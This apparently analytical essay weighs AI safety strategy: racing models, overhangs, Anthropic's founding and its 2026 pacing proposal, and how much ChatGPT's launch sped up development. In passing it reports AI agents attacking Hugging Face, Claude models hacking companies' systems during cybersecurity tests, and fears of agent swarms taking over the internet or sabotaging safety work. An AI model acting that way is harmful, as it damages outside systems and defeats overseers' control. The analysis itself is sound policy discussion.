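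A simpler argument from the debate over overhangs is that if companies will fix the obvious faults anyway, fixing them early mainly leaves fewer years for work on the less obvious problems. A critic replied that a company may work on a problem that isn't obvious enough to make the world stop until it is solved. There may never be enough time for the obvious problems either, so early work on them could still help. The original argument is strongest for research that a company would soon have funded anyway, which includes much of what Ngo covers.

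### The doomed climber

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) take the worry much further in *AI Safety: A Climb To Armageddon?* They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks you for chalk. It will help her climb higher but won't stop her falling, so if you give it to her, she will break her neck instead of her ankle. They argue that AI safety measures may be like the chalk.

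The argument has four premises:

1. AI will certainly suffer a safety failure, which they define as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful you expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse you should expect things to go.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power you should expect AI to have at its first failure.
4. You shouldn't do something if you expect it to make things worse.

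It follows that nobody should provide safety measures of this kind. The paper presents this as a puzzle in which the conclusion is highly implausible, but it is surprisingly hard to say which premise is false.

An optimist rejects the first premise. Reducing the number of failures isn't enough, because any failure that still happens will come later and be worse, so safety has to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that it can, because every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices. They add that near-perfect safety requires precise control, while almost any careless use of great power does damage. Even if AI's power to protect kept pace with its power to harm, the balance would fluctuate, and a catastrophe could happen during a single period when the power to harm was ahead.

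A safety measure can make AI much less likely to fail and still raise expected deaths. Suppose that without the measure, AI fails early and kills a million people, and everyone then gives up on it. With the measure, there is a 99% chance that AI never fails and a 1% chance that it kills all eight billion people. The measure raises expected deaths from 1 million to 80 million. To lower expected deaths, it would have to reduce the chance of disaster to below 1 in 8,000.

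But I have assumed that everyone gives up after the early failure, and the industry may not. Without the measure, if developers carry on and have a 2% chance of killing everyone later, expected deaths are about 161 million. The measure halves that number.

Cappelen and colleagues discuss this as holism, the view that one should look beyond the first failure. They give an example that counts against their own position. A terrorist will attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it means that the first successful attack is a bigger one, but you should obviously do it. They reply that with AI nobody can be sure the later disasters will happen regardless, and a small early one might prompt precautions that prevent them. They also reply that safety measures might bring the final disaster forward by making AI look like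 a good investment. Both replies are reasonable, but they turn the argument into an ordinary dispute about how people would react to an accident.

Other holists hope to learn from a serious failure. The authors answer that if safety measures make each climb worse, they make a series of climbs worse too. They admit they have no decisive argument against someone who thinks a bad enough first failure would end all climbing permanently. A third group thinks AI's benefits could outweigh even a final catastrophe. The authors consider this view too speculative to rely on.

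The remaining response is mitigation, which means limiting the damage from a failure, like putting a net under the climber. This challenges the second premise, because a fall from higher up need not be worse if there is a net. The authors reply that mitigation faces the same obstacles as prevention and can also change when failures happen. If damage grows with the square of time, a failure in year 10 does 100 units of damage, while an even chance of one in year 5 or year 15 does 125 on average. So a measure that only makes the timing less predictable can increase the expected damage. They accept that some measures, like handles fixed to the rock, both prevent falls and soften them, and that these may be worth having.

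The third premise is the most useful for judging research because it is true of only some safety work. A commenter on a forum post about the paper by Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne objected that the argument doesn't apply to the central safety proposal, which is to pause AI development. A pause holds capabilities where they are. RLHF does much more to advance them, since a company that can't make its model behave has trouble selling it and paying for the next one. A test that leads a company to cancel a release has the opposite effect. Another commenter noted that developers seem to be rushing ahead without any promising alignment method. If they would build equally capable systems without help from safety research, withholding that help achieves nothing.

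### When AI does the safety research

Companies now want AI systems to do much of the alignment research. Ngo says in *What just happened?* that Anthropic has pushed hard for this over the past year. He objects that a model better at alignment research will also be better at capabilities research. He thinks that if this project had existed a few years earlier, it could easily have invented reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

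Differential progress depends on which kind of research speeds up more. Suppose lethal AI is four years away at the current pace, and automation makes capabilities research four times as fast and safety research twice as fast. Lethal AI now arrives in one year. Although safety researchers work faster, they complete only two years' worth of work by then, instead of four.

One reason to expect this imbalance is that AI learns most easily from tasks a computer can check, such as making a program run faster, and much safety work is harder to score. Marks gives the example of investigating an incident and writing a report that leaves the reader with an accurate picture. He thinks AI has sped up such work much less. His field tries to correct this by finding ways to judge AI's work on tasks without a clear answer. Ngo expects the same methods to remove the next big obstacle to capabilities, because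 companies want to train models on those tasks. He also expects the methods to work well enough to improve current models but not to supervise much stronger ones.

Marks's plan is to proceed one generation of AI at a time. Each system must not take over, and must be capable and honest enough to help people make the next one safe. He therefore has reason to value small improvements in current models, since a model slightly less likely to sabotage safety work makes the next step slightly safer. But every step has to succeed. If each has a 95% chance of success, the chance of getting through ten is only about 60%. Ngo's main objection is that nobody can tell how close a system is to taking over, so the plan would seem to be working until it failed.

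Marks judges his own research by whether he would be glad for every AI developer to have it. He admits that he publishes less than he used to, partly because some of the work makes models more commercially valuable and he would have to argue with colleagues who want to stay ahead. Safety methods that stay inside one company help with only that company's models, while any acceleration they cause puts pressure on everyone. One of his favourite proposals is to require AI companies to devote substantial computing power to research and publish the results. That would speed up safety research relative to capabilities, and other developers could use what was published.

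## Building a safety-minded company at the frontier

When Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021, they presented their company as a more safety-conscious alternative. People who worry about AI had long feared competition between developers, but the founders, who were among them, added another competitor.

The case for building a safety-minded company at the frontier rests on four premises. The first is that powerful AI is coming whether or not one more group takes part, so staying out won't prevent it. The second is that it matters who builds it. A careful developer might test a system for longer, notice that it deceives its testers and hold it back, whereas a careless one would sell it. The third is that a careful developer at the frontier can do things that outsiders can't, such as studying the most capable models, showing rivals that precautions are affordable and telling governments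 what is coming. The fourth is that these gains outweigh the harm of adding another competitor.

The argument needs its first premise to mean that somebody would build powerful AI at nearly the same date anyway, which is harder to believe than that somebody will build it eventually. One critic thinks advanced AI could plausibly come five to ten years later if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all stopped, because everyone else either follows them or is on the wrong track. If only one of the three stopped, the delay would presumably be much shorter.

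Scott Alexander's choice between superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040 and from Facebook in 2044 tests the second premise. Suppose that in 2040 a system from OpenAI, the more careful company, would carry a 15% risk and one from Facebook a 30% risk. Waiting would be equally safe only if the four extra years cut Facebook's risk by 15 percentage points, or 3.75 points a year. McAleese's figures imply a cut of only 0.9 points a year, or 3.6 points over the four years, so OpenAI's system in 2040 would be much safer.

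In that choice, though, the careful company is certain to win, whereas a real founder has only a chance of winning and may bring the date forward for everyone by trying. The first safety-minded company could hope for the clear, unhurried lead that Alexander describes in his Astral Codex Ten essay, but each later one makes such a lead harder to keep.

### A race between teams that all fear disaster

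*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates how much safety competing teams would give up to win. In its model, each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's system works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

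A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the other teams. At *e* = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Skill mostly decides the race when µ is large, but a team can gain a lot by skimping on safety when µ is small.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning in a rival's place is worth *se* to it. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, it is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/µ = 1/*n*, so each team chooses *s* = µ/(*en*) and the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*). If µ/(*en*) is 1 or more, each team chooses total safety. Adding a team raises the risk because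 each team is then less likely to win anyway and has less to lose by lowering its safety.

The formulas in the paper give these risks when *e* = 1 and µ = 2:

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak sees that it can win only by taking risks. When all capabilities are public, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows, which is very few if the runner-up is close.

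Adding more teams can lower the risk. If skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. For example, with *e* = 0.5 and µ = 4, a third team lowers the risk from 4.7% to 3.1%. Less enmity always lowers the risk. In the table's example with three ignorant teams, halving *e* cuts the risk from 33% to zero.

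All the teams in this model have the same motives, including a desire to avoid disaster, so founders who fear catastrophe may still cut corners once they are racing. The last column below shows the model's solution if a newcomer instead always takes total precautions, whatever its rivals do. It assumes that *e* = 1, µ = 2 and nobody knows any team's capability.

| Ordinary teams already racing | Risk with no newcomer | Risk if another ordinary team joins | Risk if a totally careful team joins |
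|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 18% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 36% |
| 4 | 50% | 60% | 50% |

The careful newcomer never causes a disaster itself, but the others take more risks to beat it. With two rivals, it wins about 23% of the time but still makes the world more dangerous. With four, it wins about 4% of the time and barely changes the risk. In every row, a careful company is much better than the ordinary one it might replace, so its effect depends largely on whether it replaces a competitor or adds one. The model leaves out safety research, norms and regulation, which are most of what a careful company hopes to contribute.

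In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams also choose only once. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can stop for good at any time. Advancing the technology raises both profits and the risk of a disaster that ends all profits. While the risk is small compared with the profits, each firm continues whatever the other does. Once the risk is large enough, each prefers to stop if the other stops too. If both are known to be rational and each sees immediately when the other stops, they eventually stop, though never sooner than a firm with no competitor would.

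If each firm learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes. They certainly will if each thinks the other is too likely to be a firm that never stops. A company could therefore do some good if its rivals believed it would stop and could check whether it had. Fudenberg and Koh think this is close to the actual situation. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both favoured a pause if every competitor paused too, and Amodei added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

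*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides a little evidence on how people behave in such races. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs but built up a risk to the person choosing, capped at 10%, 60% or 90%. Participants' choices depended on their opponents' behaviour and their fear of falling behind, as well as their own attitude to risk. AI developers have less reason for restraint than these participants, because most of the risk they create falls on other people. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing also makes opponents more likely to race.

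### How much harm would cancel the benefit

Suppose existential risk is 15% if a careful company builds the decisive system, meaning the one that settles how things turn out, and 30% if anybody else does. If the company enters the race, it has a 20% chance of building that system. The risk then falls from 30% to 27%, because 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 30 = 27. In general,

*points saved = chance that the careful company builds the decisive system × (risk if a rival builds it − risk if the careful company does)*

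Entry lowers the risk by 3 points here, before counting the added competition and speed. If those raise the risk by more than 3 points no matter who wins, entry is harmful overall. The result depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Points saved by entering |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| The company has only a 5% chance of building the decisive system | 0.75 |
| It has a 50% chance | 7.5 |
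| Its own risk is 25%, because competition has made it less careful | 1 |
| It takes its 20% chance from a rival whose risk was 20% | 1 |
| Whoever is first, somebody else then builds a second system with an independent 30% risk | 2.1 |
| Rivals copy some of its precautions, and their risk falls to 27% | 5.4 |

A company that recruits from the next most careful developer may be increasing its own chance of success mostly at that developer's expense, so the fifth row could easily apply to Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI. The second system matters because a careful company's success is less valuable if it doesn't stop careless companies from following.

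If the company did harm only by bringing advanced AI forward, it would have to do so by more than three years to cancel the 3-point benefit, assuming each year of acceleration adds 0.9 points of risk. At 2.5 points per year, about 14 months would be enough. Competition could cancel the benefit more easily. If the company's entry makes its rivals hurry and their risk goes from 30% to 34%, total risk is 30.2%, and entry has done slight harm even though the company is as careful as it planned to be.

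The last row helps the company's case most, and its effect doesn't depend on the company winning. If rivals copy even a tenth of the precautions that make the difference between 30% and zero, that adds 2.4 points, nearly as much as the company's own chance of winning adds.

### The case for Anthropic

Amodei relies heavily on this kind of influence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he describes Anthropic as a middle way between building AI recklessly and leaving it to others, possibly authoritarian states. The company would show that a developer can be careful and still succeed commercially, so that rivals start competing on safety. He calls this a "race to the top".

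He says it works in recruitment too. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says that after a few such conversations those companies become much more interested in the practice. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) likes this but worries that candidates may say whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear, which would give rivals a false idea of what matters to recruits. He also points out that a company can set an example from second place, which counts against the claim that Anthropic must push the frontier to influence it.

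In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. A rival following Anthropic in this way is some support for the race to the top, though OpenAI also had its own reasons to promise more scrutiny after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

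Some of the most useful testimony comes from people who joined a frontier company while thinking badly of the whole enterprise. Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation where he had studied AI risk, to help write the document that describes how Anthropic's model Claude should behave. He feels worse about an AI industry without Anthropic than about one with it. He thinks a frontier company can do unusually valuable things, such as credibly sharing evidence of danger and supporting good regulation, and that Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. He believes this outweighs its part in speeding up AI and intensifying the race, but he is less sure of that than he'd like to be.

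Carlsmith also thinks that the technology has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic has a serious chance of playing an important part in that. He believes no developer has an adequate plan for making superintelligence safe. He spent much of a year writing up the plan he considers most promising, which amounts to getting lucky or having weaker AI systems solve the problem. He doesn't think AI's benefits currently justify the risk of building superintelligence. He writes that the only viable justification is that somebody else would build it anyway, and that a wiser world would forbid every company, including Anthropic, from trying.

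These views are consistent. Carlsmith is judging the total risk when he says that nobody should be allowed to do this, and the company's net effect when he says that Anthropic shouldn't simply shut down alone. He also separates the company's effect from his own, because a person can do good inside an organisation that does harm.

An employee who works on capabilities at Anthropic believes that the work lowers existential risk, but sees about a 25% chance that it is a horrible mistake and immensely harmful. At those odds, the work is worth doing only if the harm in the bad case is less than three times the benefit in the good case.

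Neither shows that Anthropic lowers the risk, since both chose to work there and could be rationalising. But they concede much more than a company would in its advertising, and they are hard to dismiss as people who don't take the danger seriously.

### The case against it

Critics say that Anthropic has sped up the race it joined. At first it justified training large models as necessary for safety research, and it held Claude back from the public in 2022. Some early backers, including the investor Dustin Moskovitz, understood that it would not push the frontier of capabilities. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which by its own account did push the frontier. Some employees have since said that staying behind the frontier had been a priority but never a commitment. Even if that's right, Anthropic moved from studying frontier models to competing for the lead. That increases both the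 benefit and the harm in the break-even calculation, because Anthropic has a better chance of building the decisive system but also puts more pressure on everyone else.

One defender replies that critics care far too much about small delays. In this view, if people who fear AI refuse to build it, they mainly leave the work to people who care less about the danger, and any slowdown is a minor side effect. This is a good reply if the company's staff are easy to replace, but it is weaker for the few researchers whose ideas nobody else was pursuing.

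The weakening of Anthropic's commitments does more damage to the argument. The February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the pledge to stop training more capable models if its safeguards weren't adequate, and the new promises don't cover the case where careless rivals are close behind. The 15% in the break-even calculation depends on the company holding back a dangerous system, which is hardest to do when competition is close.

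Anthropic argues that pausing alone would let less careful developers set the pace. That may be correct, but it is also the original argument for founding the company, and it can justify carrying on at almost any level of danger as long as rivals look worse. One employee who joined in 2021 had said that a severe or wilful violation of the policy would make them quit. A critic asked what could count as a violation if the company changes its promises whenever they become too burdensome.

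People also disagree about Anthropic's influence on governments. Critics of its lobbying say it helped weaken SB 1047, a California safety bill, by opposing enforcement before any harm had occurred. They also object to its criticism of New York's RAISE Act. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said the act's definitions were too broad and its fines could threaten smaller companies. The act's author replied that it applied only to companies spending more than $100 million on computing for their training runs.

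The Trump administration has made roughly the opposite complaint. Albergotti (2025) reports in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Clark of using fear to capture the regulators. Albergotti thinks that Clark and Amodei are sincere. Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, agrees, but he argues that Anthropic's reputation does harm because if the company most worried about AI is building it, everyone else can feel free to build it too. This would raise the risk from every developer, and nobody has measured how large the effect is.

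Anthropic's safety record doesn't settle how much more careful it is than other AI companies. In July 2026, it disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, and it reported another case that September. Amodei describes its incidents as similar to OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face but less severe. He attributes them partly to poor filtering of broken training environments, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). Less severe incidents are some evidence of greater care, but a few accidents can't show whether a company would halve the risk from superintelligence.

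### Amodei's call to slow down

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that careful building was no longer enough and that developers must slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were AI's growing part in its own development and the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, as badly aligned as the one in that attack, could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

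His plan has three steps. First, every frontier developer would host permanent outside evaluators, who would check its training methods as well as its finished models. He compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government help to do this, because competitors that coordinate can break antitrust law. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Pacing, as he calls it, wouldn't halt training.

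Anthropic committed only to the first step. Infobae objects that letting outsiders watch is not the same as slowing down, and that any slowdown always depends on somebody else. This is fair, but without outside evaluators nobody could tell whether a rival was keeping an agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms that would both like to stop can race to disaster because neither finds out in time what the other has done. However, when the firms in the model trust each other only moderately, somewhat faster detection can make things worse at first, because each firm waits for the other to stop before stopping itself.

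Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported the rest of the plan, but it met political opposition almost at once. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times called the essay an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

Amodei had given the Chinese some reason for suspicion. He wants China to join agreements, but he also wants tighter restrictions on its access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* criticises him for asking America to slow down and extend its lead at the same time. It also questions his comparison of a speed limit on self-improving AI to the SALT treaties, which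 limited nuclear missiles. Satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions.

A larger lead would give American companies more time to be careful, so the two aims aren't contradictory. How much time the current lead provides is uncertain. In 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated that America had about ten times China's computing power, equivalent to a lead of one to two years, and considered the cost of safety measures too small to matter. Amodei later estimated that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers or more than a few months ahead of one another.

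Those figures come from the second part of his essay, which also discusses Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks to its next model. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes him calling this delay "very substantial" in such a close race. He also wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build its successor. Anthropic now waits 14 days and exempts safety work. A 90-day wait would equal a quarter to a half of the lead over China, but it would shorten the lead by less than that because people and older models could keep working.

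The delay is the best evidence so far that Anthropic will give something up without waiting for its rivals, but outsiders can't check it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see when training begins. The company had already told investors in October that it was delaying a model by more than a month, mainly to protect it from theft. It also kept selling new products, releasing two models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Tech Trenches still believes Anthropic did postpone something, since a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk.

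Amodei has said that Anthropic also held back a model called Mythos from February to June and probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months. If so, the company has accepted real losses twice in a year. Both times it decided how long to delay and then kept competing. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should stop competing altogether, and wishes he were more confident that it would.

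Its rivals have so far had little reason to slow down in return. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. If evaluators inside Anthropic could confirm when training starts and whether the company follows the 14-day rule, Google would at least know that Anthropic had slowed down. Google could then slow down too, or use the six weeks to catch up.

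## Product launches that both speed development and alert the public

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Anthropic had already trained a similar chatbot, Claude, and was keeping it from the public for fear of starting a race. OpenAI's launch did start one, but it also showed an enormous number of people what AI could do.

Paul Christiano thought ChatGPT had such a large effect because people had badly underestimated language models. OpenAI had offered its earlier models mainly to software developers, but anyone could use ChatGPT for free. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million users in January 2023, two months after its release, and couldn't recall a consumer internet app that had grown faster.

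A launch like this affects existential risk in several ways, and each can work in both directions.

| Effect of the launch | How it could raise the risk | How it could lower the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | Developers can afford larger models sooner | Some of the money goes to safety research |
| Rivals' haste | Companies skip tests in order to catch up | Rushed products fail in public while they are still weak |
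| Users and revenue | Companies have more reason to build the next model | Developers learn how people misuse the current one |
| Public and political attention | Governments may decide to join the race | Voters and legislators may demand limits |
| Time to adapt | Much stronger systems arrive sooner | People get used to weak systems before they meet strong ones |

Microsoft's hasty launch of its chatbot Sydney both alerted the public and sped up development. Sydney's unhinged replies showed people how badly developers could control their models, but Microsoft was now competing with Google to put chatbots in front of everyone. Political attention is harder to trace to ChatGPT alone. More than 30,000 people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training more powerful models, but it came out in March 2023, a week after OpenAI released the stronger GPT-4.

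### The argument over ten billion dollars

In early 2023, in the comments on Christiano's essay about RLHF, Oliver Habryka estimated that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He had in mind the race between Google and Microsoft and the rise in OpenAI's valuation. Christiano thought the figure was far too high. He expected people to discover how good language models were sooner or later, probably when GPT-4 came out, so he preferred to ask how much investment the launch had brought forward and by how long. He still thought it reasonable to call the launch a really destructive decision.

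Christiano also objected that if every important event in AI got credit on this scale, the total would far exceed what there was to explain. He later corrected the argument. When independent events cause investment to vary, their variances add up, not their typical deviations, and a variance is the square of the typical deviation. If AI investment typically deviates by $100 billion, its variance is 100², or 10,000. A hundred independent events could each shift investment by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² is also 10,000. One launch could therefore have had an effect of $10 billion even if many other events had effects just as large.

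When Christiano asked how much total investment there was, Habryka guessed $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023, using a broad definition that included spending inside large technology companies. He thought the total could vary by about half from year to year, and that products such as ChatGPT accounted for about half of this variation. That put the variation due to products at $50 billion to $125 billion, of which $10 billion is 8% to 20%. Habryka considered this a reasonable share for by far the most successful AI product to date. Another commenter doubted the totals, calculating that if four big companies invested $50 billion each, each would need about 55,000 people working on AI. The commenter thought $50 billion for all the major companies together was more likely.

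Christiano was willing to accept the $10 billion figure once he saw that it meant an increase of only 2% to 5%. He guessed that this would speed up AGI by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the extra money lasted only a year. He guessed that, counting all effects, AGI would arrive one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, though he said he hadn't thought about it much.

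Habryka's own estimate was 8 to 16 weeks. He thought much of the extra money would go directly to AGI instead of ordinary applications, so each dollar would speed AGI up three to five times as much as the average dollar in AI. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race, which raised his average. When he learned about the 100 million users, he increased his estimate of ChatGPT's overall impact by half.

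Neither showed how they converted dollars to weeks, but a simple model gives similar numbers. Suppose progress depends only on investment, and investment doubles every year. A lasting 2% increase then brings every later level of investment forward by about a week and a half, and a 5% increase brings it forward by just under four weeks. Habryka's multiplier turns the 2% to 5% into the equivalent of 6% to 25%, which gives 4 to 17 weeks. The multiplier, which Habryka called a guess with huge uncertainty, can therefore account for most of the disagreement.

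### From weeks to risk

The table converts these estimates into existential risk, at an illustrative one percentage point for each year of acceleration.

| Estimate | AGI arrives sooner by | Added risk | Expected deaths among eight billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 1 to 4 weeks | 0.02 to 0.08 points | 1.5 to 6 million |
| Habryka | 8 to 16 weeks | 0.15 to 0.31 points | 12 to 25 million |

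Even the lowest of these figures is a terrible amount of harm for a chatbot to do. But the figures cover only the effect on timing, and both men suspected that something else mattered more. Christiano thought it might be the number of people entering the field, while Habryka was most worried about extra competitors. He considered Microsoft and Google much less careful than the leaders of the specialised AI companies, and he expected regulation to be much harder to pass once both had committed to AI. Another commenter expected it to be easier, because large companies often welcome rules that they can afford and their smaller competitors can't.

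Small effects of this kind would outweigh the change in timing. If the race that followed ChatGPT made developers slightly more careless and raised the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 20.5%, that half-point increase would exceed Habryka's highest figure. Publicity could matter as much by lowering the risk. If it made an effective international agreement two percentage points more likely, and such an agreement would cut the risk from 20% to 10%, the launch would have removed 0.2 points of risk, which is more than Christiano's estimate adds and about as much as Habryka's. Nobody has measured either effect, so we can't tell from the estimates in weeks whether the launch was good or bad overall.

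### What the boom since then can tell us

In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo calls the launch "one of the most acceleratory events in the history of AI". His figures on AI's share of American growth and on five technology companies' spending make $10 billion look tiny. Someone could reasonably conclude that Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks was far too low.

How far ChatGPT brought AGI forward depends on how much of the boom would have happened without it. GPT-4 came out about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have set off the same boom, ChatGPT moved the boom forward by 15 weeks and AGI by at most about that much. The true figure would be lower, because researchers and chip manufacturers would have kept working during those weeks. If investors needed to see a hugely popular product, and no other company would have released one for two years, ChatGPT could have brought AGI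 forward by many months. We can't tell which scenario is right from the size of the boom, because a boom that was coming anyway can be just as large. In the simple model, ChatGPT would have had to double AI investment permanently to bring AGI forward by a year.

Anthropic and DeepMind both had comparable chatbots in 2022, which is some evidence for the smaller estimates. But neither had released one. Competitors may have been able to replace ChatGPT within weeks and still have chosen not to, so the decision to launch could have mattered much more than the technology.

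OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thought that others were about to release models. On 1 October 2022, he emailed his board that OpenAI should soon release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, before the AI company Stability or someone else did. Willison quotes the email, which came out in the case *Musk v. Altman*. Altman argued that such a release would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded".

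If that were generally true, launches could reduce the number of competitors, which would be a serious argument for launching. A free model might do this by leaving newcomers with nothing to sell. ChatGPT seems to have increased the number of competitors, since its success showed investors how much money one might make.

### The case for waking people up early

Some people who fear AI were glad that OpenAI released ChatGPT. They argued that excitement and investment were inevitable once AI became good enough, and that it was better for them to come while there was still time to control the technology. One of them asked whether the public could have become concerned without the excitement, since it was a large part of why people called for regulation.

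A critic replied that safety researchers were already doing good work on text-davinci-002, the OpenAI model for software developers, and that ChatGPT mainly left them with less time. The critic accepted that ChatGPT had helped alignment research somewhat, but didn't think it had changed researchers' work very much. Another objection was that most of the new money went to capabilities.

The critic is probably right about researchers, but the wake-up argument is mostly about legislators and voters. They were never going to experiment with a tool for programmers, so the launch was the first real demonstration they saw.

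How much time the public gained from ChatGPT depends on when people would otherwise have become alarmed. Suppose GPT-4 would have alarmed them 15 weeks later. If ChatGPT brought AGI forward by one to four weeks, the world will spend 11 to 14 more weeks in a state of alarm before AGI arrives, though it has one to four fewer weeks in total. If ChatGPT brought AGI forward by 8 to 16 weeks, as Habryka estimates, the change in time spent alarmed is between seven weeks gained and one week lost. The same calculation applies to schools, courts and employers, which can adapt to weak chatbots only once people are using them.

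This makes it hard to claim a large benefit and only a small harm. If ChatGPT did little damage because GPT-4 would have started the boom anyway, then GPT-4 would also have started the alarm. If the public would otherwise have stayed unconcerned for years, investors would probably have stayed uninterested too, which means ChatGPT sped up development much more. The case for alerting the public through a launch is most convincing if a week of earlier public concern does far more good than a week of lost research time does harm. That could be true if concern leads to a treaty or a strong law, but it is doubtful if people become alarmed, nothing happens, and they get used to it.

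### What OpenAI's forecasters expected from GPT-4

OpenAI tried to predict some of these effects before it released GPT-4. The safety document in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) defines "acceleration risk" as the danger that racing would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring advanced AI sooner. OpenAI recruited forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions to predict how changing the launch's timing, its publicity and how the model was sold would affect concrete signs of acceleration.

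The forecasters expected less acceleration if OpenAI waited another six months, and also if it publicised GPT-4 more quietly than it had GPT-3. OpenAI had already spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements, partly because it was concerned about acceleration, and it launched GPT-4 without waiting another six.

OpenAI didn't publish the size of the predicted effects, so its description could fit a delay that slowed the race by two days or by two months. The forecasters were also predicting acceleration, not existential risk, and a later launch would have postponed the public's alarm too. But OpenAI can't claim that the connection between launches and racing was unforeseeable, since its own forecasters had pointed it out.

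OpenAI was less confident than the forecasters that limiting publicity would help. It wrote that recent launches had shown how little this can achieve when a model has new abilities that people can easily use. It didn't name the launches, but ChatGPT fits the description. Even if a company doesn't advertise a chatbot, it can't stop millions of users from talking about it, so the decision to release an accessible product matters more than how the company publicizes it.

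A separate analysis for the *GPT-4 Technical Report* concluded that the model would affect other countries mainly by increasing their demand for competing products. This is another way a launch can create competitors, and Habryka and Christiano did not mention it in their exchange about Google and Microsoft. OpenAI described its methods for forecasting acceleration as experimental.

### Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back

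Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains that the company began deploying Claude only when the gap between it and the best public systems had narrowed. Dario Amodei later told the podcaster Nikhil Kamath that he had worried about starting an arms race that would leave too little time to build AI safely. NDTV quotes him as saying that "probably the world gained a few months", and that Anthropic probably gave up the lead in consumer AI as a result.

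Holding back Claude could plausibly have delayed the start of the boom by a few months, since ChatGPT came out six to eight months after Anthropic trained Claude, and Anthropic would have needed some of that time to prepare a product. Advanced AI wasn't necessarily delayed by as much. If removing ChatGPT altogether would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks, holding back Claude probably delayed it by no more than that. The delay may have been shorter, because Anthropic was little known and its chatbot might not have caused the same sensation.

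The delay may not even have prevented the race it was meant to prevent. One forum commenter had heard that OpenAI employees learned what Claude could do, and guessed that OpenAI developed ChatGPT largely because somebody there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. The commenter gave this guess only about a 30% chance of being right. If it is right, training Claude did much of the harm that Anthropic hoped to avoid by not releasing it. Another commenter replied that Anthropic could still deserve credit for its restraint even if it had put pressure on OpenAI.

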